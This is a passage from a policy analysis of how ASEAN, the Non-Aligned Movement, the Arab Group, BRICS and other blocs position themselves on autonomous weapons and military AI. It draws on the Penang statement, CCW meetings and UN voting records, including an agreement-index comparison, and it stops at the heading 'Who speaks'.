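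The preamble refers to the General Assembly's December 2024 resolution on AI in the military domain, but not to the Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons from earlier that month. It lists an arms race, miscalculation, overdependence and a lower threshold for conflict as risks of military AI, and greater precision and accuracy as benefits. The statement sets no deadline, creates no duty to report and does not specify where states should negotiate rules.

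The table shows which members gain most from each passage.

| Passage | Mainly serves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Members' defence establishments are already incorporating AI | Members that use military AI | Records the practice without criticising it |
| Safeguards consistent with "respective obligations" | Members that use military AI | Adds no legal duty to those they already have |
| Responsibility cannot pass to machines | Members worried about misuse | Rules out blaming the software, at little cost to users |
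| Need to close the AI gap among members | Members that want access | Makes unequal capability a problem for the whole group |
| Technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms" | Both | Promises access but lets the owner refuse |
| Working groups to take up AI "where appropriate" | Both | Brings in foreign expertise without obliging any group to act |

The statement works like the trade in the five-member model, where a paragraph on another subject raised the reluctant member's limit. A government with little military AI gives up almost nothing by promising to use it responsibly, and in return it can ask its neighbours for training and technology. A government with more advanced forces gets a text that accepts what it is already doing. Neither had to decide whether some weapons should be illegal.

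### Members' own positions

Some members have taken their own positions, and the Philippines has the clearest record of supporting a treaty on autonomous weapons. It was one of the 13 sponsors of Protocol VI in 2022, and in December 2023 it hosted a conference in Manila on Indo-Pacific perspectives on autonomous weapons. Unlike the earlier conferences in Belén and Port of Spain, the Manila conference did not lead to a joint call for a treaty.

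The Philippines' choice of region probably made a common position much harder to reach. The Indo-Pacific includes India, which opposes a treaty, and Australia, Japan and South Korea, which had co-sponsored the US-backed draft articles that year. It also has no organisation of its own with earlier texts to copy. Costa Rica had chosen a region whose governments mostly agreed already.

Even in the Philippines, defence officials and diplomats emphasise different things. The *Chairman's Report of Track II Network of ASEAN Defence and Security Institutions* (2025) describes an August 2025 meeting in Pattaya, Thailand, where researchers from the defence institutes of nine ASEAN members discussed military AI. Speakers at NADI, the network that links these institutes, do not commit their governments. Cambodia, which had fought Thailand on their border the month before, was absent. Christine Lisette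 Castillo, the speaker from the Philippines' National Defense College, wanted ASEAN guidelines on responsible use that conform to the laws of war, but she did not propose a treaty. She also wanted closer work with technology companies and more use of AI to monitor activity at sea.

Singapore prefers voluntary principles and the CCW. Its defence ministry announced in 2021 that its use of AI should be responsible, safe, reliable and robust, and the government later endorsed a US-led political declaration on military AI. Singapore has one of the most advanced armed forces in the region and is a major buyer of American equipment, which fits its preference for principles it can apply to its own systems and its reluctance to demand a binding instrument in the First Committee. But it has also joined texts that most of its neighbours have not, including the one from the 2026 A Coruña summit, so it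 does not oppose all rules.

The positions of Thailand and Viet Nam are harder to determine. Neither is a party to the CCW, though Viet Nam signed it in 1981. Both belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, as do all the other ASEAN members, and the movement has called for a binding instrument. Membership is weak evidence of what each government wants, because the movement does not give every member a veto.

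The Thai speaker in Pattaya, a colonel at the armed forces' strategic studies centre, described what an army might gain from AI, including surveillance and "autonomous patrols" along borders to stop smugglers and insurgents. He also warned of an arms race and of soldiers relying on machines at the expense of their own judgement, and wanted shared ethical standards and a way to monitor them. A government like this could easily accept an ASEAN text that allowed the patrols and discussed the risks, but its support for a treaty would depend on the details.

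Viet Nam has a more direct reason for caution. It disputes islands and waters with China, whose armed forces are much larger, and it may see autonomous weapons as a relatively cheap way to defend them. The Philippines has a similar dispute with China but supports a treaty, so such a dispute does not by itself determine a government's position.

Indonesia supports a binding instrument. At the Pattaya meeting, its defence university proposed a regional code of conduct on military AI that would be "a binding document" with operational limits. Malaysia's defence institute also wanted binding regional policies in the long term, but suggested starting with guidelines based on ASEAN's guide to civilian AI.

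These proposals went well beyond what the ministers had adopted six months earlier. Some speakers also read more into the Penang text than it contains. The speaker from Brunei said that it underscored "human-in-the-loop" oversight, in which a person takes part in each decision, although the ministers had written only about measures relating to judgement and control. She also said that it lacked comprehensive safeguards and proposed a code of practice to provide them. Myanmar's speaker, a brigadier general, blamed part of the problem on ASEAN's consensus procedure, which he argued preserves unity and trust but can slow the adoption of strong AI-based security strategies.

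### What the ministers did next

The defence ministers returned to the subject in Kuala Lumpur in October 2025. According to The Star's *ADMM adopts Asean observer team, disaster protocol and AI defence statement*, Malaysia's defence minister, Mohamed Khaled Nordin, told reporters that the meetings would adopt a joint statement on AI as one of 25 initiatives, a record for a single year. The ministers had already adopted the statement in February, and the Kuala Lumpur Joint Declaration of 31 October only welcomed it, as a text that "promotes collaboration to enhance collective defence capabilities in AI" (ASEAN, 2025). This description omits responsibility, human control and the law, which suggests that the ministers valued the statement mainly for its promise of cooperation.

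The ministers did follow up part of that promise. In February they had named the ASEAN Cyber Defence Network as one of the channels for cooperation on AI, and in October they adopted guidelines for it and a roadmap with activities and milestones. They also adopted a paper on cooperation between their defence industries. The declaration does not describe any of these documents as dealing specifically with AI. A separate statement on ASEAN's long-term security plan, issued the same day (ASEAN, 2025), refers to "leveraging technology" but does not mention AI.

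On 1 November the ministers met as the ADMM-Plus with their counterparts from Australia, China, India, Japan, New Zealand, Russia, South Korea and the United States. This wider group includes the countries that supply ASEAN's weapons and several governments that oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons. Its members find it difficult to agree on anything contentious. In 2015 the ministers abandoned a joint declaration because China and the United States could not agree whether to mention the South China Sea.

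The ADMM-Plus joint statement (2025) does not mention AI. It lists seven working groups, from maritime security to military medicine, none of which explicitly covers AI, and bases practical cooperation on "flexible, voluntary, nonbinding" contributions. The February request that these groups take up AI may still have had some effect, since a group on cyber security could easily add it to an existing programme. But the ADMM-Plus has not adopted an AI policy of its own.

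The Philippines took the chair for 2026, and because it is the member that most strongly supports a treaty, its term is a useful test of the chair's influence. Its defence department listed AI as a key area for the year, along with maritime security, disaster resilience and peacekeeping, according to The Star's *Philippines aims to push for practical defence cooperation for Asean members* (2025). In July the foreign ministers met in Manila and discussed how to strengthen ASEAN's capacity to respond to AI. *59th ASEAN Foreign Ministers' Meeting and Related Meetings in Manila* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, mentions this alongside supply chains.

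AI was no longer prominent when the defence ministers met in Cebu in October. They adopted one statement for the 50th anniversary of ASEAN's Treaty of Amity and Cooperation and another for the 20th ADMM. *Gibo pushes rules-based defense cooperation at ADMM-Plus* (Angeles, 2026) reports that these reaffirmed shared principles, regional cooperation and ASEAN's central role. The Philippine defence secretary, Gilberto Teodoro, opened the wider meeting with three priorities that did not include AI: respect for international law, continued practical cooperation, and food and energy security.

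In the model, a new chair can make a group's text much stricter, but only up to what the most reluctant member will accept. The Philippines' year as chair is consistent with the group having already reached that limit in Penang, and equally consistent with the chair having cared more about the South China Sea. Diplomats have also made most of the Philippine case for a treaty, and a defence secretary may have had little interest in spending his year on it.

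Singapore took over as chair of the defence ministers' meetings on 29 October, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore takes over ASEAN defence meetings chairmanship from the Philippines* (2026). On 17 November, while the CCW parties were meeting in Geneva, ASEAN and India committed to the responsible and ethical use of AI in disaster management, according to IANS's *India, ASEAN commit to ethical use of AI in disaster management* (2026), and Japan announced a partnership with ASEAN on AI safety and security, according to EconoTimes' *Japan and ASEAN Adopt Economic Resilience Statement at Manila Summit* (2026).

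### Empty words or the most that members could sign?

A sceptic could call the Penang statement empty. Its strongest principle was six years old, its reference to human control commits nobody, and a government could build almost any autonomous weapon without breaching the statement. Later events support this view, because the ministers soon described the text as a plan for building capabilities and added no limits in the next two years. Campaigners cannot learn from the statement whether ASEAN supports a treaty.

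A more generous reading is that ministers could agree on little because their countries buy weapons from different suppliers. Viet Nam's armed forces depend largely on Soviet and Russian equipment. The Philippines is a treaty ally of the United States and has also bought missiles from India. Thailand has Chinese tanks and American and Swedish fighter aircraft. Each government needs its suppliers for spare parts, training and future purchases, so it will hesitate to sign a text that favours one supplier's rules over another's. On this view, ministers settled on what no supplier would object to, then used that agreement to obtain help from all of them.

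There is good evidence that ASEAN avoids choosing between suppliers. In 2025 the Malaysian chair called the United States "a proponent of security", China "a critical promoter of global prosperity" and India "a powerhouse of ideas and discoveries" (Malay Mail, 2025). Members planned naval exercises with each of them. At their meeting that November, ASEAN's army chiefs supported using AI in disaster relief and agreed to carry out their statement "without intervening and disrupting any existing bilateral and multilateral cooperation" (ACAMM, 2025).

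The balance may become harder to keep. In Cebu, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed a framework for defence cooperation between the United States and ASEAN, which he called "practical" (Angeles, 2026, *US proposes defense cooperation framework with ASEAN*). Singapore will work on it with Washington and the other members in 2027, according to The Star's *Singapore to steer ‘mutually beneficial’ US-Asean defence framework amid regional sensitivities* (2026). China sent only its defence attaché to the wider meeting the next day, the lowest-ranking representative it had ever sent.

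Rival suppliers only partly explain why the ministers avoided autonomous weapons, because a rule requiring human judgement for every strike would apply equally to Russian, Chinese and American equipment. Members could accept it without taking sides. Their own security concerns are at least as good an explanation. Several members face a much stronger neighbour at sea, and others are fighting insurgents at home, so they have reasons to avoid limits on autonomous weapons whoever supplies them. Most Latin American governments had no such concerns when they signed the Belén communiqué.

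It is also hard to show that members could not have agreed on a stronger text, because no stronger draft that a member refused has become public. All ten governments had accepted the need for safeguards on human judgement and control in the preamble, so they could probably have moved that sentence into the commitments without much difficulty. The statement may have gone no further because defence officials wrote it for their own purposes and nobody pressed them for more.

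The generous reading of the Penang statement is more convincing about its purpose. Ministers gave members with weaker forces a reason to ask for training and technology, and the defence institutes used the text as a starting point for proposals on codes and guidelines. The statement will look like a cautious first step if the ministers adopt a code of conduct under Singapore's chairmanship. Otherwise, the sceptics will have the better case, at least on rules for weapons.

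## Groups whose members openly disagree: the Non-Aligned Movement, the Arab Group and BRICS

All of ASEAN's defence ministers could sign their text because it left out autonomous weapons. The Non-Aligned Movement has called for a binding instrument on these weapons since 2018, although India, a founder and its most populous member, does not want one. Governments within the Arab Group and BRICS also disagree about whether there should be one.

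### A treaty call that outlasts objections

The Non-Aligned Movement began in 1961 as a meeting of states that had joined neither Cold War alliance. It has no charter or permanent secretariat, so individual members do the drafting. Venezuela, then the chair, submitted a working paper to the expert group on the movement's behalf in March 2018, asking for a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations, and submitted another in 2020. Indonesia, which also favours a treaty, speaks for the movement in the First Committee.

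The movement's speakers have repeated the demand ever since, which makes it harder to remove. Once a group has published a text, failure to agree on a change leaves the old text in place, whereas the five-member model assumed that a group without an agreement stays silent. A reluctant member can then no longer threaten to leave the group without a position, so its best chance of keeping a sentence out is when someone first proposes it. That chance is small in the movement, because its guidelines define consensus as substantial agreement, which need not be unanimous.

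India wants to keep the subject in the CCW, where it has a veto. At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, its ambassador called the expert group's result an important accomplishment and mentioned the two-tier approach without criticism. But he also said states live in "differing security realities" and that talks on an instrument should find common ground "without leading to a fragmentation of the normative sphere". He was probably warning against a treaty that the main military powers would not join, or one negotiated outside the CCW. He made a similar case on mines, praising the CCW's protocol for respecting the defence needs of states with "long borders". India has disputed borders with China and Pakistan.

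India rarely criticizes the Non-Aligned Movement's text in public. In the First Committee, its delegates usually associate themselves with the movement's statement in a sentence and then give India's own view. India also votes independently of the movement. In November 2023, when the committee first voted on a resolution on autonomous weapons, four of the five states that voted against it were members of the movement: Belarus, India, Mali and Niger. India may have objected as much to bringing the subject into the General Assembly as to the resolution's content.

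India loses little under this arrangement, because the movement cannot turn its position into a CCW decision without India's consent. Opposing the sentence every year would annoy governments whose support India wants on other subjects.

Other members also endorse the movement's statement while taking their own positions. According to the UN transcript of the First Committee's 24 October 2025 meeting, Malaysia associated itself with the statement but did not ask for a treaty. It welcomed that year's consultations in New York and said it would keep following the talks in the CCW, a convention it has not joined. Algeria said that a binding instrument could not wait any longer.

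### What the members asked for in September 2026

Nobody spoke for the Non-Aligned Movement, the Arab Group or BRICS in the general debate at the preparatory meeting. Twelve of their members spoke for their own countries, and the United Nations transcript shows that their positions differed widely.

| State | Group | Request on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines, Sri Lanka | Non-Aligned Movement | A mandate to negotiate a binding instrument |
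| Palestine | Non-Aligned Movement, Arab Group | The same or, failing that, a special conference |
| Panama | Non-Aligned Movement | A sixth CCW protocol |
| Cuba | Non-Aligned Movement | Immediate negotiations on a treaty banning LAWS |
| Bangladesh | Non-Aligned Movement | Negotiations on "an effective international instrument" |
| South Africa | Non-Aligned Movement, BRICS | Structured discussions until states agree on a negotiating mandate |
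| Peru | Non-Aligned Movement | Progress from the agreed elements, form not specified |
| India | Non-Aligned Movement, BRICS | Further work in the CCW on common ground |
| Brazil | BRICS | Negotiations, preferably on a binding protocol |
| China | BRICS | New rules on emerging technologies and a programme of work acceptable to all |
| Russia | BRICS | Further discussion only |

Five of the nine members of the Non-Aligned Movement asked for a binding treaty, but none of the nine mentioned the movement's own call for one. South Africa was more cautious than the African Group had been a week earlier.

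The members also disagreed about the CCW's decision rule. Panama complained that states were using consensus as a veto, and Sri Lanka did not want consensus to block progress. Bangladesh, which also wanted negotiations, called the consensus-based approach "particularly valuable". So although most of the members that spoke wanted the same result, the movement could hardly have presented a common position on procedure either.

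### How Switzerland came to preside

At their annual meeting in 2025, the parties decided that the president of the November 2026 review conference would come from the Non-Aligned Movement, following the custom of rotating offices among the groups. But the Ugandan ambassador who opened the preparatory meeting reported that the movement was "not in the position to present a candidate". The next group in line, the Western European and Others Group, nominated Switzerland's disarmament ambassador on 17 June 2026, and the parties endorsed him a week later by silence procedure.

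The Ugandan ambassador gave no reason for the movement's failure. Disagreement over a treaty may have contributed, for example if some members did not want a president whose government campaigned for one, but there is no public evidence of this. A shortage of volunteers would explain the outcome just as well. Candidates had been scarce even for the much smaller meeting of 2025. A review conference takes months of consultations, and the president of this one would also have to deal with the dispute between Russia and the EU over observers.

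The Non-Aligned Movement did not put forward a name as a group, but one of its members came forward on its own. Peru's ambassador volunteered to chair the committee that would deal with autonomous weapons, probably the hardest job at the conference after the presidency.

The movement lost some influence over the conference's documents, because the president helps prepare the final declaration. The loss was probably small, since a president from the movement would still have needed the consent of Russia and the United States, and presidents are expected to be neutral.

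### The Arab Group and its other weapons issues

The Arab Group decides by consensus, so one member can keep a call for a treaty out of its statements. In the First Committee's vote of November 2023, Saudi Arabia, Syria and the United Arab Emirates abstained while most of the group voted in favour. When Algeria appealed for a binding instrument in October 2025, it spoke for itself rather than for the group.

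Palestine was the only Arab state to speak in the general debate in September 2026, and it raised autonomous weapons as part of a wider complaint about the war in Gaza. Its delegate spoke first about the bombing of towns, unexploded munitions and white phosphorus, then argued that companies and armies test new targeting systems mainly on people in the Global South, including Palestinians, and sell them abroad as "battle-tested". Palestine wanted a ban on weapons that target people and on weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. If the review conference refused to start negotiations, Palestine wanted a special conference, which a majority of the parties can call under Article 8 of the convention.

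Linking weapons issues in this way can bring governments into the talks. Palestine, for example, cares about autonomous weapons partly because of how Israel fights. Linking issues can also give governments a reason to stay out of a treaty. Egypt has refused for decades to join the Chemical Weapons Convention while Israel remains outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An Arab government that reasoned the same way about autonomous weapons could support a ban in principle but decline to join one that Israel rejected.

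### BRICS leaves the subject out

Unlike the Non-Aligned Movement, BRICS cannot overrule a dissenting member, so in practice every member has to accept the text. The opening paragraphs of the New Delhi Declaration (BRICS, 2026) list consensus as part of the "BRICS spirit", repeating the wording of the previous year's declaration.

The security section of BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025) has 25 paragraphs, on subjects that include nuclear danger, an arms race in space, cyber security, terrorism and the crisis in Haiti, but none of them mentions autonomous weapons or military AI. The leaders discussed AI just before that section, as an opportunity for development that needs global governance. The passage closest to the weapons talks is a general condemnation of violations of international humanitarian law, which Russia could sign easily because it argues that existing law is enough.

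The disarmament paragraph of BRICS's 2026 New Delhi Declaration (Chinese text, *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言（全文）*) closely follows the one from Rio. It again covers nuclear risks, nuclear-weapon-free zones and the proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. The main addition is a note that UN experts had finished a study of nuclear-weapon-free zones. The paragraph does not mention autonomous weapons.

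Brazil's position shows that the omission was not due to a lack of interest. Brazil had led the joint statement of 2025 and wanted a binding protocol. But Russia wanted no new rules, and in the model a member with a preference of 0 accepts only a text at 0, which is the same as saying nothing about the subject. Brazil could have tried to trade for a mild sentence on a point such as human responsibility, which Russia had already accepted in the 2019 guiding principles. There is no public sign that Brazil tried, although it chaired BRICS that year.

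BRICS supports treaties on some subjects. In Rio, its leaders backed negotiations on a legal instrument to prevent an arms race in space, and called a draft treaty by Russia and China an important step towards it. They urged all states to sign the UN convention on cybercrime, which Russia had first proposed, and asked for the quick adoption of a convention on terrorism, a long-standing Indian proposal. Members had initiated all of these treaties, and no other member had strong reasons to resist them. Even on space, the leaders added that "practical and non-binding commitments" could help, which accommodated governments that expected no treaty soon.

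When the members cannot leave a dispute out of a text, they refer to their separate national positions. The Rio text's passage on Ukraine begins "We recall our national positions", which let the leaders mention the war without agreeing about it. The Middle East became the harder subject in 2026, when the conflict there divided Iran and the United Arab Emirates, both members since 2024. The foreign ministers met in New Delhi in May and did not agree on a joint declaration, according to Defence24's *BRICS summit reveals fault lines over Middle East* (2026). India instead issued BRICS's *Chair’s Statement and Outcome Document* (2026), a type of document that only the chair has to sign, and it recorded that "some members" saw the conflict differently.

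The leaders did reach a joint text in September, after sharp differences between the two countries (Deccan Chronicle, *BRICS Leaders Voice Concern over 'Growing Risks' of Nuclear Conflict*, 2026). In Rio they had condemned the strikes on Iran as a violation of international law. In New Delhi, in a paragraph on the region's rising tension, they reaffirmed their national positions and asked all sides for restraint. The agreement was a success for Indian diplomacy, but that paragraph does not show a shared BRICS position on the conflict.

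The members have agreed more firmly on procedure. In 2021 their leaders wanted to preserve the "consensus-based nature" of multilateral disarmament instruments, according to the Russian news agency TASS. In Rio they endorsed consensus both for setting up a permanent UN body on cyber security and for its later decisions. Brazil and South Africa thus endorsed the kind of rule that lets Russia block the negotiations they want in Geneva. Brazil seemed to recognize this problem in September 2026, when it asked for working methods that "enable, rather than prevent" the CCW's humanitarian work, but it did not propose giving up consensus.

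### Which positions keep any force

A group's position has some force if other states can use it to predict what the members will do, or can hold a member to it. Text carried over from earlier statements does poorly on both counts. The movement's call for a treaty shows what most members were willing to accept in 2018, and a member can leave it in place for years without acting on it. Ireland's speech to the preparatory meeting is a small sign of how little weight the call now carries. To show that many governments wanted negotiations, its delegate cited the African Group's statement and one that Brazil had delivered for 47 states, but not the movement's call. The movement is more than twice the size of either group, though it may simply have had nothing as recent to cite, since both statements were from the previous week.

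Vague verbs commit members to even less. In Rio, the leaders "note the initiative of some BRICS Members" to create a single UN working group on space, which shows other governments that the initiative exists and that not every member had joined it. They also welcomed a General Assembly resolution commissioning the study of nuclear-weapon-free zones, but a year later, in the Chinese text, they only noted it. A phrase about national positions commits them to nothing on the substance, though it does at least show that they disagree.

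A group can have a usable position without specifying a legal form. The African Group left the form open in August 2026 but asked for a particular decision at a particular conference, so other delegations could check whether each member supported that decision. The 2018 working paper made a nominally stronger demand by calling for a treaty, but it was easier to ignore because it had no deadline.

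Open dissociation weakens a text the least. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye, which belongs to none of these three groups, joined the consensus on the expert group's report on its last evening but put several reservations on record. Its delegate said Türkiye would read "must" as referring to each state's existing obligations, and would not accept that the words on human judgement and control created a new legal standard. Türkiye also opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding instrument. The other delegations kept their wording and knew the limits of Türkiye's consent.

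A member of the Non-Aligned Movement could do the same with the movement's call for a treaty. The call would keep its strength, and outsiders could count the governments behind it. They learn much less from India, which associates itself with the whole statement and expresses its disagreement in its votes and national speeches. The movement publishes no list of supporters of the call, so anyone who counts all of its roughly 120 members as supporters is also counting India.

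## How united each bloc is: votes, joint statements and speaking time

India associates itself with a statement calling for a treaty but decides its votes independently. Most blocs have members that do something similar, and UN records identify them. The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, and its roll calls list each government's vote. Signatures and speeches in Geneva show which members put any effort into a shared position.

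### The agreement index

The political scientists Simon Hix, Abdul Noury and Gérard Roland devised an agreement index to measure how united party groups are in the European Parliament. It takes the largest of a group's yes, no and abstain counts, subtracts half the sum of the other two, and divides the result by the sum of all three. A group scores 1 if all its members vote the same way and 0 if they split evenly among the three options. In December 2024, 22 EU members voted for the resolution on autonomous weapons and five abstained, so the EU scored (22 − 2.5)/27 = 0.72.

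If s is the largest camp's share of the votes, the formula reduces to 1.5s − 0.5. Each member that leaves the largest camp therefore lowers the score by 1.5 divided by the number of votes cast. One dissenter lowers the EU's score by about 0.06 and a ten-member ASEAN's by 0.15, so a single vote affects a small bloc's score more. The index also treats an abstention the same as a vote against, although governments often abstain at the UN to avoid openly opposing their partners.

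The table shows the index for the United Nations roll calls of 22 December 2023 and 2 December 2024. The AU count excludes the Sahrawi Republic, and ASEAN has ten members here because Timor-Leste joined only in 2025. "Absent" includes delegations that were in the room but did not vote.

| Bloc | 2023: yes / no / abstained / absent | Index | 2024: yes / no / abstained / absent | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
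| EU (27) | 27 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 1.00 | 22 / 0 / 5 / 0 | 0.72 |
| AU (54) | 39 / 1 / 3 / 11 | 0.86 | 51 / 0 / 0 / 3 | 1.00 |
| ASEAN (10) | 10 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 1.00 | 10 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 1.00 |
| CELAC (33) | 27 / 0 / 0 / 6 | 1.00 | 30 / 0 / 1 / 2 | 0.95 |
| All UN members (193) | 152 / 4 / 11 / 26 | 0.87 | 166 / 3 / 15 / 9 | 0.85 |

Mali voted against the 2023 resolution, and Madagascar, Niger and South Sudan abstained. A year later, all the African states that voted were in favour. The EU became less united. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania, all on its eastern flank, supported the 2023 resolution but abstained in 2024. Nicaragua also moved from support to abstention, and was the only CELAC member to vote differently from the rest of its bloc.

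The whole Assembly scored 0.87 and 0.85 (bottom row), so a bloc picked at random from the world's states would probably have scored about as high as these blocs. The AU was no more united in 2023 than the UN as a whole, and the EU was less united than the UN in 2024, when five EU members accounted for a third of all abstentions in the Assembly vote. ASEAN's perfect scores also mean little, because its members all voted for resolutions that most of the world supported. Singapore and the Philippines could do so while disagreeing about a treaty.

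### Absent members and silent ones

The calculation leaves out absent members, which can make a bloc look more united than it is. CELAC scored 1.00 in 2023, but only 27 of its 33 members voted. Five of the six absentees (Antigua and Barbuda, the Bahamas, Belize, Dominica, and Saint Kitts and Nevis) belong to CARICOM, which had adopted its declaration in Port of Spain less than four months before the vote.

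Those absences are weak evidence that these states had changed their minds. The vote took place three days before Christmas, and small missions often cannot staff every meeting. Sierra Leone also missed it, yet hosted the Freetown conference on autonomous weapons four months later.

Attendance alone can change the totals. In November 2023 the First Committee approved the same resolution by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, a news item from a civil society project on digital policy. The resolution had 12 fewer supporters in the December vote. In the committee, Mali and Niger were the only African states to vote against it and none abstained, so the AU scored 0.92 to 0.94, depending on how many of its members took part. Seven weeks later, in the December vote, it scored 0.86. Niger had moved from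 a no to an abstention, which does not affect the index, but Madagascar and South Sudan had also become abstainers. African opinion on autonomous weapons is unlikely to have changed much in those weeks, so we should not read much into a difference of 0.05 or so between two votes.

Governments can explain their votes in the committee, but most that broke with their bloc have not. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024) lists nine states that explained their vote on autonomous weapons in their own names, but not Nicaragua or any of the five EU abstainers. The United States also read an explanation for a group of states that may have included some of the five. France, Egypt and South Africa gave explanations too, although all three voted for the resolution in December. A government usually explains a yes vote because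 it has a reservation about the text, so the index probably overstates agreement even where every member voted the same way.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

On 1 December 2025 the Assembly adopted its third resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United Nations library entry lists only these totals, but Burundi voted against, so the AU's score can be no higher than 0.97. Burundi had voted for both earlier resolutions. It did not explain its vote in the committee, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). Austria, Indonesia and Liberia explained their positions, and Britain spoke for a group of states.

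The committee had approved that resolution on 6 November by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), it called on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations. In the Assembly, the paragraph containing that request received 138 votes in favour and 5 against, with 14 abstentions, twice as many as on the whole resolution. Another 20 states voted on the whole resolution but not on the paragraph. Delegations can request a separate vote on any passage, so a government can withhold support from one sentence and still be counted among the 164 states that voted for the whole resolution. Votes on whole resolutions therefore overstate unity.

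The October 2026 resolution went further and called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations" on an instrument. The First Committee approved it on 29 October by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the opponents as Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* confirms the number in favour.

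None of the five opponents belongs to the EU, the AU, ASEAN or CELAC, so any dissent in these blocs was by abstention. Burundi and the Republic of Congo abstained, which puts the AU between 0.92 and 0.94. Løvold does not name the abstainers. With full attendance, the EU would have scored 0.61 if the other seven were all members and 1.00 if none were. The total number of abstentions therefore does not show whether the EU's eastern members returned to voting with the rest of the bloc.

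The resolution lost little support over its stronger request, and seven more states voted in favour than in the committee vote a year earlier. Some governments may have hardened their positions, but the request was also still only a recommendation to a forum where Russia and the United States could refuse it, so a yes vote did not commit any state to accept a treaty.

### Harder votes on related subjects

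We can check whether these blocs hold together under more pressure by looking at other First Committee votes from autumn 2025. The following scores come from the United Nations record of that session.

| Subject of the vote | EU | AU | ASEAN | CELAC | All voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI in general, whole text (163–5–5) | 1.00 | 0.96 to 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.91 at most | 0.91 |
| Transparency in armaments, whole text (149–0–25) | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
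| South-East Asia's nuclear-weapon-free zone, one paragraph (106–9–35) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.56 |

The last two rows show that, among states that voted, the EU was more united than the AU on transparency in armaments and less united on the nuclear paragraph. On transparency in armaments, which concerns reporting weapons and arms transfers, all 27 EU members voted in favour. The AU split, with 36 in favour and 12 abstaining. Nine of the 12 also belong to the Arab League, whose other members mostly abstained too. On the nuclear paragraph, 18 EU members abstained, six voted against, and only Austria, Ireland and Malta, none of them in NATO, voted in favour. Every African state that voted supported the paragraph, but about two fifths of the 54 did not vote.

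We therefore can't infer a bloc's unity on one subject from its unity on another. Even with permanent staff and formal rules, the EU can be completely united on one weapons text and badly divided on another, when members' alliances or neighbours give them different interests. The AU split over transparency between members that also belong to a second bloc and those that don't.

Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States supported a similar resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed this one. The US delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology. No EU or ASEAN member followed the United States by voting against the resolution or abstaining, though many rely on American protection or equipment. Burundi voted against it, while Argentina and Nicaragua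 abstained.

But the members were under little pressure, because the resolution mainly set up a further exchange of views. A text on AI in the command systems of nuclear weapons came closer to a commitment, and support fell to 118 votes, with 9 against. The United Nations press release on the Assembly's meeting lists France, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic among those against. France is the only EU member with nuclear weapons, so the subject divided the EU in a way that general language on military AI had not.

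### Who signs

Signing a joint statement takes more effort than voting yes, because a government has to approve the wording in advance and let another state read it out in its name. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), which declared the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, lists 42 signatories, 39 of them parties to the CCW and three observers. Fourteen of the 42 are EU members, 12 belong to CELAC, three are African (Lesotho, Malawi and Sierra Leone) and one, Thailand, belongs to ASEAN. The other 12 include Norway, Pakistan and Switzerland.

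The EU looks much less united by this measure. If we count signing as a yes and not signing as a separate camp, the 14 signatories and 13 non-signatories give an index of 0.28, compared with 0.72 in the Assembly nine months earlier. The comparison is rough, because a government can fail to sign for reasons unrelated to the text. The Netherlands, for example, probably did not sign because its ambassador was chairing the talks. But the most reluctant members are the same by both measures, since all five EU states that abstained in 2024 also did not sign. Eight others, including Czechia, Greece and the Netherlands, had voted yes but were not on Brazil's list.

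Some absences are harder to explain. The Philippines wants a binding treaty more than any other ASEAN member does, but it did not sign Brazil's statement. No CARICOM member signed either, although CARICOM's 2023 declaration asked for much more than the statement did. Many Caribbean states are not parties to the CCW, but observers could also sign, as Kiribati and Samoa did.

Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria joined the statement in November 2025, bringing the total to 46 states, according to Stop Killer Robots. In August 2026 Brazil read an updated version for 47 states. Automated Decision Research reports that four of the 47 had never before expressed support for negotiating from the text, so at least three of the earlier 46 were no longer on the list. Angola and Malawi were among those missing, though they may not have changed their positions. The African Group's speech that morning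 covered Malawi, which is a party.

The campaign's headline figure is higher. By September 2026, Automated Decision Research counted 76 states, 70 of them parties to the CCW, that had supported negotiations based on the text. It added the 46 states of 2025, 26 that first expressed support in March 2026, and four that first did so in August. Most of the 26 probably came from the African Group's statement, since about half of the group's 54 members are parties and only six African states had signed before.

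The claim that a majority of the convention's parties support negotiations therefore depends on how much weight we give one group statement. A majority of the 128 parties is 65, so the claim fails if six of the 70 counted as supporters do not stand by the statement made on their behalf. Without the African parties that had never signed individually, the total would fall to around 50. Burundi, which abstained on the October 2026 resolution, is presumably one of the 70.

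The total also calls for caution because Automated Decision Research belongs to a campaign that wants a treaty and benefits from a high number. The total is cumulative, so it still includes any government that supported the text in 2025 and then lost interest. States also endorsed versions dating from May 2025 to 31 August 2026, before delegations cut the text in the last week, and some may like the final version less. However, the campaign publishes the names, so governments can complain if it misrepresents them, and it acknowledges that some of the 76 have not supported a legally binding instrument.

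### Who speaks

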